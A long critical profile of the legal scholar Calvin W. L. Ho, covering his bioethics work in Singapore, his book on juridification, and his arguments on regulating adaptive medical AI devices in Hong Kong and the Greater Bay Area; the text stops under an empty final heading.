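# Calvin W. L. Ho: from bioethics in Singapore to law in Hong Kong and the governance of medical AI

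## Legal training and bioethics work in Singapore

Calvin Wai-Loon Ho is a lawyer who works in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, health and the life sciences. The field also includes advising governments and hospitals on these questions. He is an associate professor at Monash Law School in Melbourne, where he writes about global health law and the governance of new health technologies, including AI.

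### Degrees and legal practice

Ho qualified as a lawyer before he came to bioethics. Monash University dates a law award from Cambridge to 1998, his admission as an advocate and solicitor in Singapore to May 1999, and his admission as a solicitor in Britain to April 2002. (Monash's entry for 2002 names the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom, which did not open until 2009. The correct body, the Senior Courts of England and Wales, appears in *Calvin Wai-Loon Ho*, The Conversation's author profile from his years at the National University of Singapore (NUS).) He earned further degrees while working: an LLM, a master's in law, from Cornell in 2004; a BSc in economic sociology from the London School of Economics in 2008; an MSc in financial economics from the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in 2009; and a JSD, a research doctorate in law, from Cornell in January 2013.

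It is less clear where Ho took his first law degree. According to The Conversation and HKU Law (2019), the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong (HKU), he studied law at NUS and Cambridge, but Monash lists no NUS degree. The Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's profile, *Dr. Calvin Wai-Loon HO*, lists a single LLB without naming the university. Cambridge gives its law undergraduates a BA, so the LLB very probably came from NUS. The Cambridge award of 1998 would then be a further degree, perhaps a second LLM. This is an inference that none of the profiles settles.

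He practised in London and Singapore with Linklaters Allen & Gledhill. He was also an Assistant Director of the Legal Aid Bureau, the office in Singapore's Ministry of Law that helps people who cannot afford a lawyer. Monash lists this post as a past one, without dates, but The Conversation's profile lists it as current alongside his NUS job, so he held both for some time.

### The Bioethics Advisory Committee

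Singapore's Cabinet set up the Bioethics Advisory Committee in December 2000 to examine the ethical, legal and social issues in biomedical research and to recommend policy. Its remit was to safeguard people's rights and welfare without holding back biomedical science. It advised a government committee on the life sciences and could not make law. Its members included doctors, scientists, a newspaper editor, a retired judge, a parliamentary counsel, a philosopher and an official from the office of the Mufti, Singapore's senior Islamic authority.

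Ho worked on the staff of the Bioethics Advisory Committee as Senior Research Associate, from October 2001 to May 2011 according to The Conversation. In its first report, in 2002, the committee recommended allowing research on human stem cells under tight regulation and banning reproductive cloning completely. Later reports covered tissue banking, ethics review, genetic testing and personal data.

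Those dates are awkward because they would put him in the post before his English admission, and through the award of his Cornell LLM and both London degrees. The committee's reports confirm only the later years. *Personal Information in Biomedical Research*, published in May 2007, lists "Mr W Calvin Ho" in the secretariat, as do the reports of 2008 and 2010. The 2007 list also gives the dates on which other staff joined or left, the earliest being February 2006. It gives no date for Ho, so he had very likely started by then. The 2001 start date comes from one profile, and no official source confirms it. It is still possible, since he could have studied at a distance or on leave, and a lawyer can gain admission in a second country without working there at the time.

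The secretariat was small. In 2008 and 2010, Sylvia Lim headed it, and only two of its members, Ho and the psychologist John Elliott, had research titles.

The Bioethics Advisory Committee's *Donation of Human Eggs for Research* (2008) shows how the committee usually worked. In November 2007 the committee sent a consultation paper to 94 institutions, 21 of them fertility clinics. It held a public talk, took comments online and received 23 written responses. A working group weighed these against foreign guidelines and the advice of an international panel, whose members included the Canadian law professor Bartha Maria Knoppers, with whom Ho was still publishing in 2026.

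Payment was the hard question, because stem cell scientists needed more eggs than fertility patients could spare, but paying healthy women for eggs might draw in those who needed the money too much to refuse. The committee chose to allow compensation for lost time and earnings, but only for women who underwent the procedure specifically for research, and the amount could not depend on the number or quality of their eggs.

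The same shortage led to the next problem. Some scientists had begun to put human cell nuclei into animal eggs emptied of their own nucleus, which makes a "cytoplasmic hybrid". Others injected human stem cells into animals, which makes a "chimera". The Bioethics Advisory Committee's *Human-Animal Combinations in Stem Cell Research* (2010) accepted both under conditions:

- Scientists may create the hybrids only where there is strong scientific merit and potential medical benefit. They must stop the hybrids' development by day 14, or earlier if the first trace of a body axis appears, and must never implant them in a uterus.
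- They must not let the chimeras breed, and must take particular care not to create an animal that might have human consciousness.
- A single national body, with lay members, should review and monitor the work.
- Staff may refuse to take part on grounds of conscience.

The Ministry of Health's *MOH accepts Bioethics Advisory Committee recommendations on Human-Animal Combinations* (2010) followed within the month.

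The committee did not credit passages to individual staff, so no paragraph can be attributed to Ho, but there was plenty of work for a lawyer. The 2010 report includes a table, about eight pages long, comparing how selected countries regulate hybrids and chimeras. Ho later devoted a chapter of his book to this kind of comparison, using the egg and human-animal projects as cases. He also edited *Bioethics in Singapore*, published in 2010 while he was still on the staff.

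### Juridification in Bioethics

The book that came out of this period has the word "juridification" in its title. Juridification is the process by which people come to handle a matter through law and law-like rules and procedures. Ho uses the word more hopefully than sociologists of law, who have often used it to complain about law spreading into schools, families or workplaces and pushing out the habits that governed them before.

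One example of bioethics work in Singapore, though not Ho's own, is the Bioethics Advisory Committee's *Research Involving Human Subjects* (2004), which dealt with institutional review boards, the panels that examine research on people before it starts. At the time, Singapore's law required independent review for drug trials but not for other medical research. The committee recommended that a board approve all medical research on people, with lighter review for work of little or no risk, and that the Ministry of Health accredit the boards.

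It then described how a board should behave. Members with a personal interest in a project must stand aside. The board must give those involved a fair hearing, keep minutes and put its decisions and reasons in writing. These are the manners of a court, in a body that is not one, recommended by a committee with no power to legislate. (An NUS law professor, Terry Kaan, chaired the subcommittee that prepared the guidelines.)

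Guidance also became law. In 1998 the Ministry of Health adapted an international guideline on good practice in drug trials. The regulations on clinical trials then incorporated it by reference, so researchers had a legal duty to follow it.

Ho (2016), in *Juridification in bioethics*, calls this kind of mixing the "hybridization" of law. He studies how research on human pluripotent stem cells is governed. These cells can turn into nearly any cell type in the body, and scientists at first obtained them from embryos. He follows Singapore over more than 15 years and compares it with the United States, Britain and international science policy. He starts by asking what is "legal" about bioethics, since so much of it consists of reports, guidelines and committee meetings.

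Ho argues that law set limits for bioethics, but that its techniques also helped to make bioethics into a public sphere and what he calls an emergent "civic epistemology". The phrase comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, and means the ways a society presents, tests and uses knowledge in public. Ho had already borrowed it for an article on the committee's stem cell work. In *Stem cell science and its public*, Ho, Capps and Voo described a "public" that emerged in response to the committee, and argued that this public and the science drew on a shared form and helped to produce each other.

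Ho's method combines ethnography at several sites with actor-network theory. The theory comes from the sociology of science and traces how people, documents and things together produce a result, without assuming that people matter most. Documents are important in Ho's account because they carry ideas from one institution to another. He continued to use the theory afterwards, and in 2020 published a chapter proposing it as a method for comparative law.

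According to Gordana Pelčić's 2018 review in the journal JAHR, *Juridification in Bioethics* opens by contrasting American and European bioethics. American bioethics developed under the influence of the civil rights movements and was built on autonomy and rights, while in Europe doctors kept their authority over medical ethics and bioethicists had a more marginal role. A later chapter begins with the attempts in the United Nations General Assembly to prohibit reproductive cloning, then discusses the writing of a "local" script in guidelines for stem cell research.

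The chapter on chimeras and hybrids is the easiest to connect with the committee's work. Ho treats both as "regulatory placeholders", which legal technique turns into objects that a regulator can control. The 2010 report fits that description well. The committee started from the very broad notion of a "human-animal combination", picked out two types that mattered to scientists in Singapore, defined each and set separate limits on each. This gave a name, a time limit and a supervisor to a laboratory preparation with no settled moral status. The committee left out true hybrids, made by fusing human eggs or sperm with those of another species, because it considered them of no scientific interest.

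Ho's chapter on risk discusses egg donation and separates assessing a risk from managing it. The committee cited a review of more than 4,000 cases in one egg donation programme, 0.54% of which involved moderate to severe ovarian hyperstimulation, a reaction to the hormone injections that can threaten life when severe. Assessing that risk does not settle who should look after a woman who falls ill. The committee assigned that duty to the researchers and their institutions.

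In the last substantive chapter, Ho asks why bioethics committees take on a half-judicial form. Pelčić's summary gives three reasons: the form bears on the committees' legitimacy, it keeps juridification from "crowding out" other social and political norms, and it suits a civic epistemology that is still developing. The second reason is surprising and departs from the older complaint about law. A committee that uses a court's procedures without having its powers lets religious leaders, scientists and patients argue in their own terms.

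Ho's account of how law works through small things such as definitions, comparative tables and consultation papers is persuasive, and the committee's reports support it. The claim about a public sphere is harder to accept. The state appointed the committee, the committee chose which bodies to consult, and it received 23 written replies on egg donation. A sceptic could say this was just a well-run consultation. Ho would presumably reply that there was no existing public to consult, and that the consultations helped to form one. That may be right, but it makes the claim difficult to test, since almost any response to the committee would then count as evidence of a public.

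Ho had spent years on the staff of the committee he was studying. This was a great advantage for an ethnographer, since few outsiders could have followed a report from first draft to ministry. It also gave him a stake in concluding that the committee's work had built something of civic value.

Pelčić does not raise either point. Her review is friendly and mostly descriptive. She describes Ho's book as a great help to readers thinking about law's part in the construction of the embryo, and as a call to every bioethicist to reconsider the place of law in their own reflection. The book does not seem to have been widely cited. HKU's library record shows no Scopus citations for it, although Scopus covers books patchily.

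### NUS and the international posts

After working for the committee, Ho became an Assistant Professor at the Centre for Biomedical Ethics, part of the NUS medical school. His profiles do not give a start date, but The Conversation places the job after the committee post, so it began no earlier than May 2011. The centre already had ties to the committee. Its director, Alastair Campbell, sat on the committee, and Benjamin Capps, Ho's co-author on the stem cell article, had written a background paper for the egg donation report while at the centre.

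Much of his work in these years was practical committee work. He sat on Singapore's National Transplant Ethics Panel, Ministry of Health advisory committees for transplantation and genetic testing, the Singapore Nursing Board and a hospital bioethics committee. According to a speaker biography at the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, he also served on the ethics committee of the Singapore Medical Association and was Editor-in-Chief of *Asian Bioethics Review*. In 2013 he published an edited book on genetic privacy.

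Ho was Co-Head of the World Health Organization (WHO) Collaborating Centre for Bioethics in Singapore from 2014 to 2019, according to the dates in CERCLE's *Calvin Wai-Loon Ho*. WHO designates existing institutions as collaborating centres to support its programmes.

In 2015 Ho joined the ethics review board of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical aid organisation that does research in places where wars and epidemics make ordinary consent and oversight difficult. Around the same time, he began co-heading the Accountability Policy Task Team of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing genetic and health data. He has belonged to the alliance's regulatory and ethics group since 2016.

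The PHG Foundation's *Dr Calvin W L Ho* credits him as an author of the 2017 WHO guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance, the ongoing collection of health data about whole populations. In the model he had worked with in Singapore, a researcher asks a donor or patient for consent and a board checks the terms. That model is harder to apply to surveillance, because a health authority tracking an outbreak often cannot ask everyone for consent.

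Ho left NUS at the end of 2019, and HKU Law welcomed him as an associate professor on 30 December. He was to teach a course on the regulation of biomedical research, and his listed subjects already included AI.

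## Posts, projects and collaborators in Hong Kong and Melbourne

Ho worked at HKU for about four years. By February 2020 he was publishing from its law faculty, and he later became co-director of the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law (CMEL). HKU's faculties of law and medicine founded CMEL in 2012, and it counts the regulation of health technologies among its flagship research areas. In 2023 its co-directors were Ho, from law, and Gilberto Leung, a neurosurgeon, from medicine.

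Much of CMEL's work on AI was Ho's own. The Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *AI & Digital Health*, a list of its output, has 23 publications. He wrote or co-wrote 16 of them, including every one dated before 2024. (The oldest, from 2019, predates his arrival.)

Ho moved to Monash University in Melbourne between October 2023, when he still gave HKU as his affiliation, and June 2024. Leung, Song and Ho's *Existing and Emerging Capabilities in the Governance of Medical AI* (2024), a letter published that June in *Asian Bioethics Review*, gave Monash as his main address. The most likely date is December 2023, when Monash says he took up two fellowships, one at CMEL and one at the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank at Cambridge. He would hardly have needed a research fellowship at CMEL while he was its co-director. Eric C. Ip, a law professor at HKU, held the law faculty's co-directorship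 by May 2025. Monash still listed Ho as an associate professor in late July 2026.

### Three grants

Ho won two grants in 2021. WHO paid for a comparison of how India and China had digitalized their public health measures, with Ho as principal investigator. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal funder of medical research, paid for "Machine M.D.", a project on how to regulate AI in healthcare, with Ho as a co-investigator.

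Colleen Flood, a health law professor then at the University of Ottawa, led the Canadian work. Her team held six workshops, each on one product. The products included an app that predicts suicide, a self-driving wheelchair, a triage tool for a children's emergency room and a tool that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest in children in intensive care. Participants asked whether Canada's existing laws on privacy, liability, discrimination and informed consent were good enough for each product.

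The third grant, HK$554,741 from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council, funded a project on the "regulatory governance" of medical AI in the Greater Bay Area from November 2022 to October 2024. This region of southern China comprises Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong province, and has three legal systems. Ho uses "regulatory governance" to mean steering conduct through state and non-state actors and legal and non-legal instruments.

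It is unclear who led this project. In September 2024 the University of Hong Kong's public record of the grant, *Regulatory Governance of AI in Medicine in the Greater Bay Area*, listed Leung as principal investigator and Ho as one of several co-investigators. By December 2025 the university no longer listed Ho at all. But Ho's Monash profile lists him as leading a project on the regulation of medical devices, funded by the Research Grants Council and the WYNG Foundation, which also supports CMEL.

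Ho most likely won the grant and passed it to Leung partway through, when Ho left for Melbourne. HKU's record lists Leung as both principal investigator and co-investigator, which could happen if someone promoted him and forgot to delete the old entry. Leung belongs to the medical faculty, but the grant is missing from the university's *List of Awarded Projects*, which covers that faculty's 76 awards for 2022–23, so the project may have started in the law faculty. None of this is proof, and the Monash profile could refer to another grant. It could also be out of date, since it uses the present tense for a project that HKU marks as completed.

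The original team suited the subject well. Leung and Ip worked in Hong Kong, Du Li taught law at the University of Macau, Ji Ping ran clinical research support in Shenzhen, and Haihong Zhang oversaw research ethics at Peking University.

### The 2023 conference and Ho's main collaborators

Most of this team met in public at a conference that Ho and Leung chaired at HKU from 9 to 11 May 2023. The Centre for Medical Ethics and Law (2023) announced three themes: the governance of medical AI, the governance of data (especially genomic data), and participation in regulation.

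Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave the opening address on China's rules for AI and the gaps in them. Ji presented interviews and other qualitative research from Shenzhen, where her team had asked companies, researchers and ethics committees what hindered good ethics review. Flood presented the Canadian workshops.

In his talk, Alessandro Blasimme of ETH Zurich argued that "upstream" regulation, which acts before a product reaches patients, is unlikely to prevent the ethical harms it targets and may slow technical progress. His examples were generative AI, bias and the demand that AI outputs be explainable. He preferred to spread responsibility among more people and institutions.

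The conference also included people from outside academia. Neeraj Mahboobani, a radiologist at Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Hong Kong, described AI he already used on stroke patients and a newer program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Local companies, including a telehealth service for Chinese medicine, took part in a closed session. A manager from the Hospital Authority, which runs Hong Kong's public hospitals, spoke on the last day. The programme of the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law lists no speaker from the Chinese, European or American regulators whose policies the conference was meant to cover.

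Two of the speakers, Barry Solaiman and I. Glenn Cohen, previewed their *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*. Ho's first long piece on the Greater Bay Area appeared in that book a year later.

Leung contributed the medical profession's perspective. He was then president of the Hong Kong Academy of Medicine and a consultant at Queen Mary Hospital, and he also has two law degrees. This combination is useful in a field where lawyers often write about clinics without having worked in them.

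Zhang and her team had spent ten years building Peking University's procedures for ethics review, and she trained the university's researchers in them. Her talk covered China's 2021 personal information law and the national rules on ethics review that four government bodies had issued in February 2023, less than three months earlier.

Karel Caals, Ho's most regular co-author, is a research fellow at Ho's old centre at NUS in Singapore. Caals trained as a health geographer and did his doctoral fieldwork on the training of health workers in Timor-Leste, so he is more interested in health systems than in legal texts. He and Ho have written together on health insurance, kidney medicine and the EU's AI Act. He is also assistant editor of *Asian Bioethics Review*, which Ho used to edit. One 2024 issue carried the letter with Leung, the AI Act paper and Ho and Caals's short piece "Governance of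 Medical AI". That is a lot from one group in a single issue, though this is common in small fields.

The PHG Foundation contributed expertise in European law and policy writing. Colin Mitchell, its head of humanities, spoke in 2023 on how British and EU device law applies to AI that is opaque or keeps changing. The foundation's role then grew, and its staff helped CMEL organise a second conference in November 2024 and helped draft the closing analysis of the report that followed.

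### A medical device at the Hong Kong border

Ho has twice written at length about the Greater Bay Area. His 2024 chapter, "Convergence in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Software as Medical Device", deals with software that has a medical purpose but isn't part of a hardware device. His article in *Policy Studies*, subtitled "Regulatory rule of law and AI sovereignty", came out online in 2025 and in print in 2026.

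Regulatory convergence usually means that regulators' requirements become more alike, because they adopt the same standards or accept each other's decisions, while each keeps its own law. AI sovereignty usually means a government's control over the AI its people rely on, including the data and computing power behind it. "Regulatory rule of law" is a less settled phrase, but it most naturally means that regulators must themselves follow published and predictable rules, even when they work through guidance and pilot schemes.

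Convergence and sovereignty conflict. A regulator that accepts a neighbour's approval gives up some control, and a government that insists on control over data makes it harder to build one product for both sides of the border. For example, a company might sell software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, like the program at Mahboobani's hospital, and want doctors in both Hong Kong and Guangdong to use it.

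In Hong Kong the company applies to the Department of Health to have the software listed. The Hong Kong Department of Health's *Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices (AI-MD)* (2024) sets out what the company must have on file:

- the source and size of the data used to train and test the software, and how people labelled it;
- the type of AI model;
- test reports that support any claim about accuracy;
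- evidence that the output is related to the medical condition;
- the way doctors should use the result, and the exact software version.

The company must also report later changes to the department, such as a decision that a specialist no longer needs to check the software's findings. The requirements are stricter if the software keeps learning after installation. The company must explain the learning process in its application and have a way to detect faults and return to an earlier version.

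A hospital in Guangdong cannot rely on the Hong Kong listing alone. The ordinary route is registration with the National Medical Products Administration, China's regulator of drugs and devices. China has no single law on AI in healthcare, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), so it regulates such AI mainly through its medical device rules. A national catalogue assigns products such as image analysis software to Class II or Class III, the two higher risk classes.

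Since 2020, selected hospitals in Guangdong have also been able to use products that Hong Kong or Macao has approved, without national registration, under a scheme called the Hong Kong and Macao Medicine and Equipment Connect. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2026) reviewed its first five years in *Cross-jurisdictional access to innovative drugs and devices*. By December 2025 the scheme covered 71 hospitals and had admitted 77 devices and 63 drugs. The first device was a spinal rod for a nine-year-old with scoliosis. It replaced about ten operations because doctors can lengthen it from outside the body with a remote control.

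For the brain-scan software, a selected hospital would have to apply and show a clinical need. The province would then decide without a new scientific assessment by the national regulator. The hospital would take full responsibility for the safety risks.

Peng and colleagues accept that this sacrifices scientific review for speed. They call the trade-off defensible because the Chinese government formally accepts Hong Kong's and Macao's standards as adequate. That argument is nearly circular, since whether the government should accept those standards is what needs defending. The worry is greater for AI, because the Hong Kong department requires companies to keep most of the information about training data and testing and to supply it on request. An official may never have asked for it, so Guangdong could be relying on a check that nobody carried out in detail.

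There are also practical obstacles. The University of Hong Kong–Shenzhen Hospital had introduced 11 devices by late 2024, while several hospitals that joined in 2023 had introduced none. The scheme's rules on separate storage, temperature monitoring and a licensed importer were plainly written for physical goods, whereas software can change overnight with an update. According to Cisema's *Guangdong Releases 2026 Guideline for Importing Hong Kong and Macao Medical Devices* (2026), a consultancy's notice, Guangdong rules in force since 8 August 2026 require more detail on clinical need, clinical advancement and safety, although they make repeat applications easier. Brain-scan software would probably have to do something that products already registered on the mainland do not.

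Data is the harder problem, because the company would want scans from Guangdong as well as Hong Kong to improve its software. In December 2023 the Hong Kong government and China's internet regulator announced a standard contract for moving personal information between Hong Kong and the mainland cities of the Greater Bay Area, according to Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office (2024). The contract helps, but the two sides still have different laws.

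The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, also found that China's AI ambitions increase the pressure to pool health data at home while reinforcing the limits on access from abroad. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own data law, so it doesn't fit clearly into either category. In May 2026 a senior Hong Kong official told legislators that differing data rules were also a major obstacle to building a shared AI model for legal services in the region, according to MLex's *Hong Kong flags cross-border data hurdles for Greater Bay Area legal AI* (2026). It might therefore be easier to send the brain-scan software across the border than the scans needed to improve it.

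CMEL's report of May 2025 covered Hong Kong's side of this. It came out of the November 2024 conference, which officials from Hong Kong's Department of Health and Digital Policy Office attended. The speakers compared the EU's general AI law with the lighter approaches of Britain and the United States and Canada's middle course. They broadly agreed that governments should tie medical AI governance to device regulation, monitor products throughout their life and coordinate internationally. Ho, by then at Monash, contributed a paper on AI in assisted reproduction in Hong Kong. Du and a colleague covered the same subject for Macao and mainland China.

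By then, Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office had an ethical framework with twelve principles, and the privacy commissioner had issued three documents on AI. But *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), an abstract for a Hong Kong healthcare convention, found no explicit framework made for medicine. This slightly overstates the gap, because the Department of Health had had requirements for AI devices since January 2024. Those requirements mainly concern the manufacturer and its product, however, and leave open much of what a hospital should do before it buys the software and what a doctor should tell the patient.

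Guangdong has gone further than Hong Kong in turning its arrangements into law, at least for imports. The Connect scheme started as a pilot at one hospital in January 2021, came under interim regulations that August, and gained the force of a provincial statute in December 2024. Ho described the same kind of juridification in Singapore, where guidance on drug trials became binding. Hong Kong, despite its stronger reputation for the rule of law, put its requirements for AI devices in a technical reference under an administrative system.

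### Epidemics and antibiotics

Ho has kept working on public health alongside medical devices. In 2020 he joined WHO's working group on COVID-19 ethics and governance, and wrote with Caals and Zhang on how the pandemic was digitalizing life in East Asia. He returned to the subject in a chapter published in 2026 on whether Hong Kong's digital measures against epidemics are proportionate. Under the legal principle of proportionality, a measure that limits people's rights must serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary and do more good than harm. For a compulsory contact-tracing app, a court or government would ask whether it slows infection, whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and what happens to the data afterwards.

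Since January 2023 Ho has co-chaired WHO's expert group on the ethics of social listening and infodemic management. An infodemic is a flood of information during an outbreak, much of it false or confusing. Social listening means following what people say online and elsewhere so that health authorities can learn what worries them and address it. It raises the same problem of consent as disease surveillance, which Ho worked on earlier. A government that monitors vaccine rumours can also use the same tools to monitor its critics.

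His work on antibiotics is further from AI. He is one of 22 investigators on a British Academy project based at the University of Oxford, which runs from January 2024 to 11 December 2026. Its aim is to find ways to contain antibiotic resistance without burdening people unfairly. For instance, banning the sale of antibiotics without a prescription could slow resistance but leave a village with no doctor worse off. The work connects to digital technology through "One Digital Health", which brings digital tools into One Health, the approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. In a 2022 article he called for a global framework to share the benefits of such tools, including AI, fairly between countries. In May 2026 he published a 24-page article on "microbial rights" in the journal *Public Humanities*.

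## From research ethics to the regulation of medical devices that learn

Ho published his first paper on medical AI, *Governance of automated image analysis and artificial intelligence analytics in healthcare* (Ho, Soon and colleagues, 2019), while he was still in Singapore. He wrote it with a neurologist and an imaging specialist from the National University Hospital, and with Karel Caals. They thought radiologists' fear of losing their jobs to AI might be a distraction. They wanted the profession to check that the software has clinical value, learn enough to judge it, look for bias and be wary of recommendations that nobody can explain.

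Breast screening was one of their examples. Studies in Britain and the United States found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI software than without it, but the benefit was less clear when compared with adding a second radiologist. A radiologist who has dismissed a suspicious feature will probably dismiss it again when software highlights it, whereas a colleague who disagrees is more likely to make sure the patient gets follow-up.

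The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes ethics, regulation and governance as three distinct but overlapping supports of the digital world. Ho and his co-authors doubted that the three were so distinct, and treated ethics and regulation as parts of governance. This fits Ho's account of Singapore's Bioethics Advisory Committee, whose ethical advice took the form of definitions and procedures. The committee work probably contributed to his view of AI, though this is an inference.

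He made the same pairing in a 2020 commentary, *Deepening the Normative Evaluation of Machine Learning Healthcare Application*, whose full title proposes adding regulatory governance to ethical considerations.

Melissa McCradden and colleagues had proposed a research ethics framework in which developers test medical AI in three stages: on old records, then silently on current patients without affecting their care, and finally in real treatment. In a second commentary, *Scaling up the Research Ethics Framework for Healthcare Machine Learning*, Ho and Malpani (2022) considered this framework in the context of global health and discussed how global governance could strengthen the role of low- and middle-income countries.

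### The divide between research and treatment

Medical ethics has long separated research from treatment. The Belmont Report, which an American national commission wrote in the 1970s, defines medical practice as what a doctor does solely for the wellbeing of a particular patient. Research is meant to produce knowledge that applies to other people too. A researcher may therefore burden one person for the sake of others, so an ethics board reviews the project and participants normally give consent.

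A new medical device usually moves from research to treatment. Ho's *When Learning Is Continuous* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on health research regulation, describes a typical device that goes through a pilot on 10 to 15 people, a feasibility study on 20 to 30, and a main trial on 100 to 300. After approval, doctors use the device as ordinary treatment, although the company may keep collecting data.

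This sequence suits a locked device, which always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive device keeps learning from patients' data during use. A scan that helps to diagnose one patient may also change how the device analyses the next patient's scan, so the research never fully ends. Ho concluded that regulators should reconsider treating research and practice as separate domains, and that continuous learning calls for "more robust and responsive" regulation.

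Ho gave a qualified yes to the question of whether AI needed regulation now, partly because regulators could adapt the existing framework for devices. He was disagreeing with those who preferred to wait, such as the lawyer Chris Reed. Reed had given a qualified no, because medicine already had rules and hurried new ones would rest on a poor understanding of the technology.

The chapter describes the blurred line between research and treatment better than it explains the consequences for patients. Ho moves quickly from that line to product regulation, and he does not settle whether a patient whose scan trains the device has become a research subject with a right to refuse.

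### IDx-DR as a "risk object"

Ho's main example in all three longer papers is IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to loss of sight. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it as the first AI system to detect the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A clinic photographs the patient's eyes and uploads them to a server. If the software finds more than mild disease, the patient sees an eye specialist. If not, the patient comes back in 12 months.

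Ho (2023), in *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*, describes the evidence behind the decision. The company tested IDx-DR in primary care on 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy, and compared its results with expert readings of the images. The FDA judged that a missed case would do limited harm, since the disease progresses slowly and doctors would recommend further screening. A false alarm would lead only to an examination by a specialist. IDx-DR was new but of low to moderate risk, so it went through the De Novo route, which is less demanding than the route for high-risk devices.

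Later products of the same type can usually rely on a comparison with IDx-DR and need no new clinical evidence. (In 2019 Ho and his co-authors had expected the authorization to raise the threshold for similar software. One line of the 2021 chapter also puts IDx-DR itself on the comparison route, which is a slip.)

The developers had locked IDx-DR's algorithm before the trial, so it could no longer learn. Ho and his co-authors therefore called it "questionable" in 2019 whether anyone had tested the AI feature at all, and Ho repeated this in 2021. That goes too far, because the trial tested what the algorithm had already learned, which is the part that examines patients. It did not test continued learning, which the FDA did not authorize. IDx-DR is therefore an example of regulators avoiding the problem of adaptive devices.

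Ho calls the authorized product a "risk object" because an algorithm's dangers are not fixed until people define it as a medical device, state its purpose and connect it to particular harms. For IDx-DR, these harms were mainly missed cases and false alarms. After these steps, officials can calculate the risk, assign a class and set controls. The idea resembles the "regulatory placeholders" in his book on Singapore.

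The definition also determines what regulators leave out. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a body in which national regulators develop common principles, classifies "software as a medical device" by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the decision about care.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives management | Software informs management |
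|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest impact on patients. It includes software that analyses images to decide on treatment for an acute stroke. Diagnosing a serious condition is category III, while merely informing its management is category I. (These categories are separate from the FDA's three device classes.)

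The category depends heavily on the manufacturer's own statement of purpose. If a company said that its retinal software only helps a clinic decide whom to refer, rather than that it diagnoses a serious disease, the category might drop from III to II. The table also leaves out the underlying technology, so a locked program and an adaptive one with the same stated purpose get the same category, even though only the adaptive one will change over time. This is the best evidence for Ho's complaint about risk classes.

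### The argument from the right to science

In 2023 Ho gave his case a basis in human rights law. The human right to science is the right to take part in scientific progress and enjoy its benefits. It appears in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Ho divides it into the public's right to benefit and contribute, scientists' right to do research, and the state's duty to provide laws and policies that make both possible. His argument then has five steps:

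1. Risk classes assume that a device's function stays stable after approval.
2. Adaptive devices change in use, so the class may stop fitting.
3. Regulators could insist on locked devices, but this would withhold benefits from patients, hold back scientists and leave states short of their duty.
4. Newer rules follow a product through its whole life and cope better with change, but they still involve mainly regulators and manufacturers.
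5. States therefore owe wider participation, which "regulatory networks" could provide.

Risk classes do assume stability, but Ho doesn't want to abolish them. He grants they still suit ordinary devices and the many AI-based ones with a fixed risk profile. But even a fixed program can become less reliable if a clinic buys a different camera or starts to see different patients. Approving a device only once has weaknesses even without AI. Ho cites a study that found devices were six times more likely to be recalled if the older device used for comparison had itself had the most serious kind of recall.

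Adaptive devices can drift away from their approved behaviour. Learning can make a program worse, because it may pick up a false association from new data or overwrite what it learned earlier. Regulators may still be able to control the change. They could require the company to set limits in advance, test each new version and return to the old one if performance falls.

The claim about withheld benefits is the weakest. A company can collect new data, retrain a locked program, test it and release a better version, so patients still get the improvement, only later. Ho would need to show that learning in daily use helps patients much more than regular updates do, but he doesn't compare the two. A regulator could also cite the right he relies on in favour of locking a device. By his own account, the UN committee that interprets the covenant tells states to apply the precautionary principle to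 risky research and to make sure that treatments rest on evidence.

Ho's argument about who takes part in regulation is stronger. He reviews the newer measures in detail, including identification numbers that let regulators trace a device from factory to disposal, and a European device database that only national authorities could use when he wrote. The quality rules encouraged regulators and companies to work together but did not include patients and healthcare providers. He acknowledges some progress, such as the FDA's plans for clearer labels and China's explicit principle of governance across society.

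The next step in Ho's argument, to regulatory networks, is less well supported. He adapts the idea from the political scientist David Levi-Faur. A network links many kinds of actors who depend on one another, without a hierarchy. Regulators, companies, clinicians and patients would pool what they know and prepare for problems. Ho names the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, where he had worked, as a similar network, and suggests that a regulatory sandbox could be another.

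He does not say who would choose the patients, what they could decide or what would happen if they disagreed with the regulator. Someone must still be able to take a dangerous device off the market, which requires a hierarchy.

Ho's argument also has a legal gap, because he takes most of his regulatory material from the FDA, which the covenant does not bind. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. The argument is stronger for China and the members of the European Union, which have ratified it.

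The 2021 chapter already contained most of the social theory behind the networks. Both texts draw on Ho's own research on the Singapore committee and its "public", and on the anthropologist Annelise Riles, who found that people in a network need not share values. Both also use Mariana Valverde and colleagues' study of Megan's Law, the American laws on notifying communities about sex offenders. Courts applying these laws combined a scientific risk scale with legal judgment, which Ho takes as a model of a "common fund of knowledges".

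It is a strange model for participation. According to the passages Ho quotes, the mixture let courts present the law as an objective measure rather than a punishment, and made prosecutors and judges look more reliable. Experts and officials gained authority, but nothing in Ho's account suggests that the offenders or their neighbours gained any. The same could happen in a network on medical AI if companies supplied most of the knowledge.

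The main addition in 2023 was the right to science. Ho had probably formed his view of participation in Singapore and later found a right that could turn it into an obligation. This too is an inference, since he doesn't describe it that way.

### Whether better risk regulation would be enough

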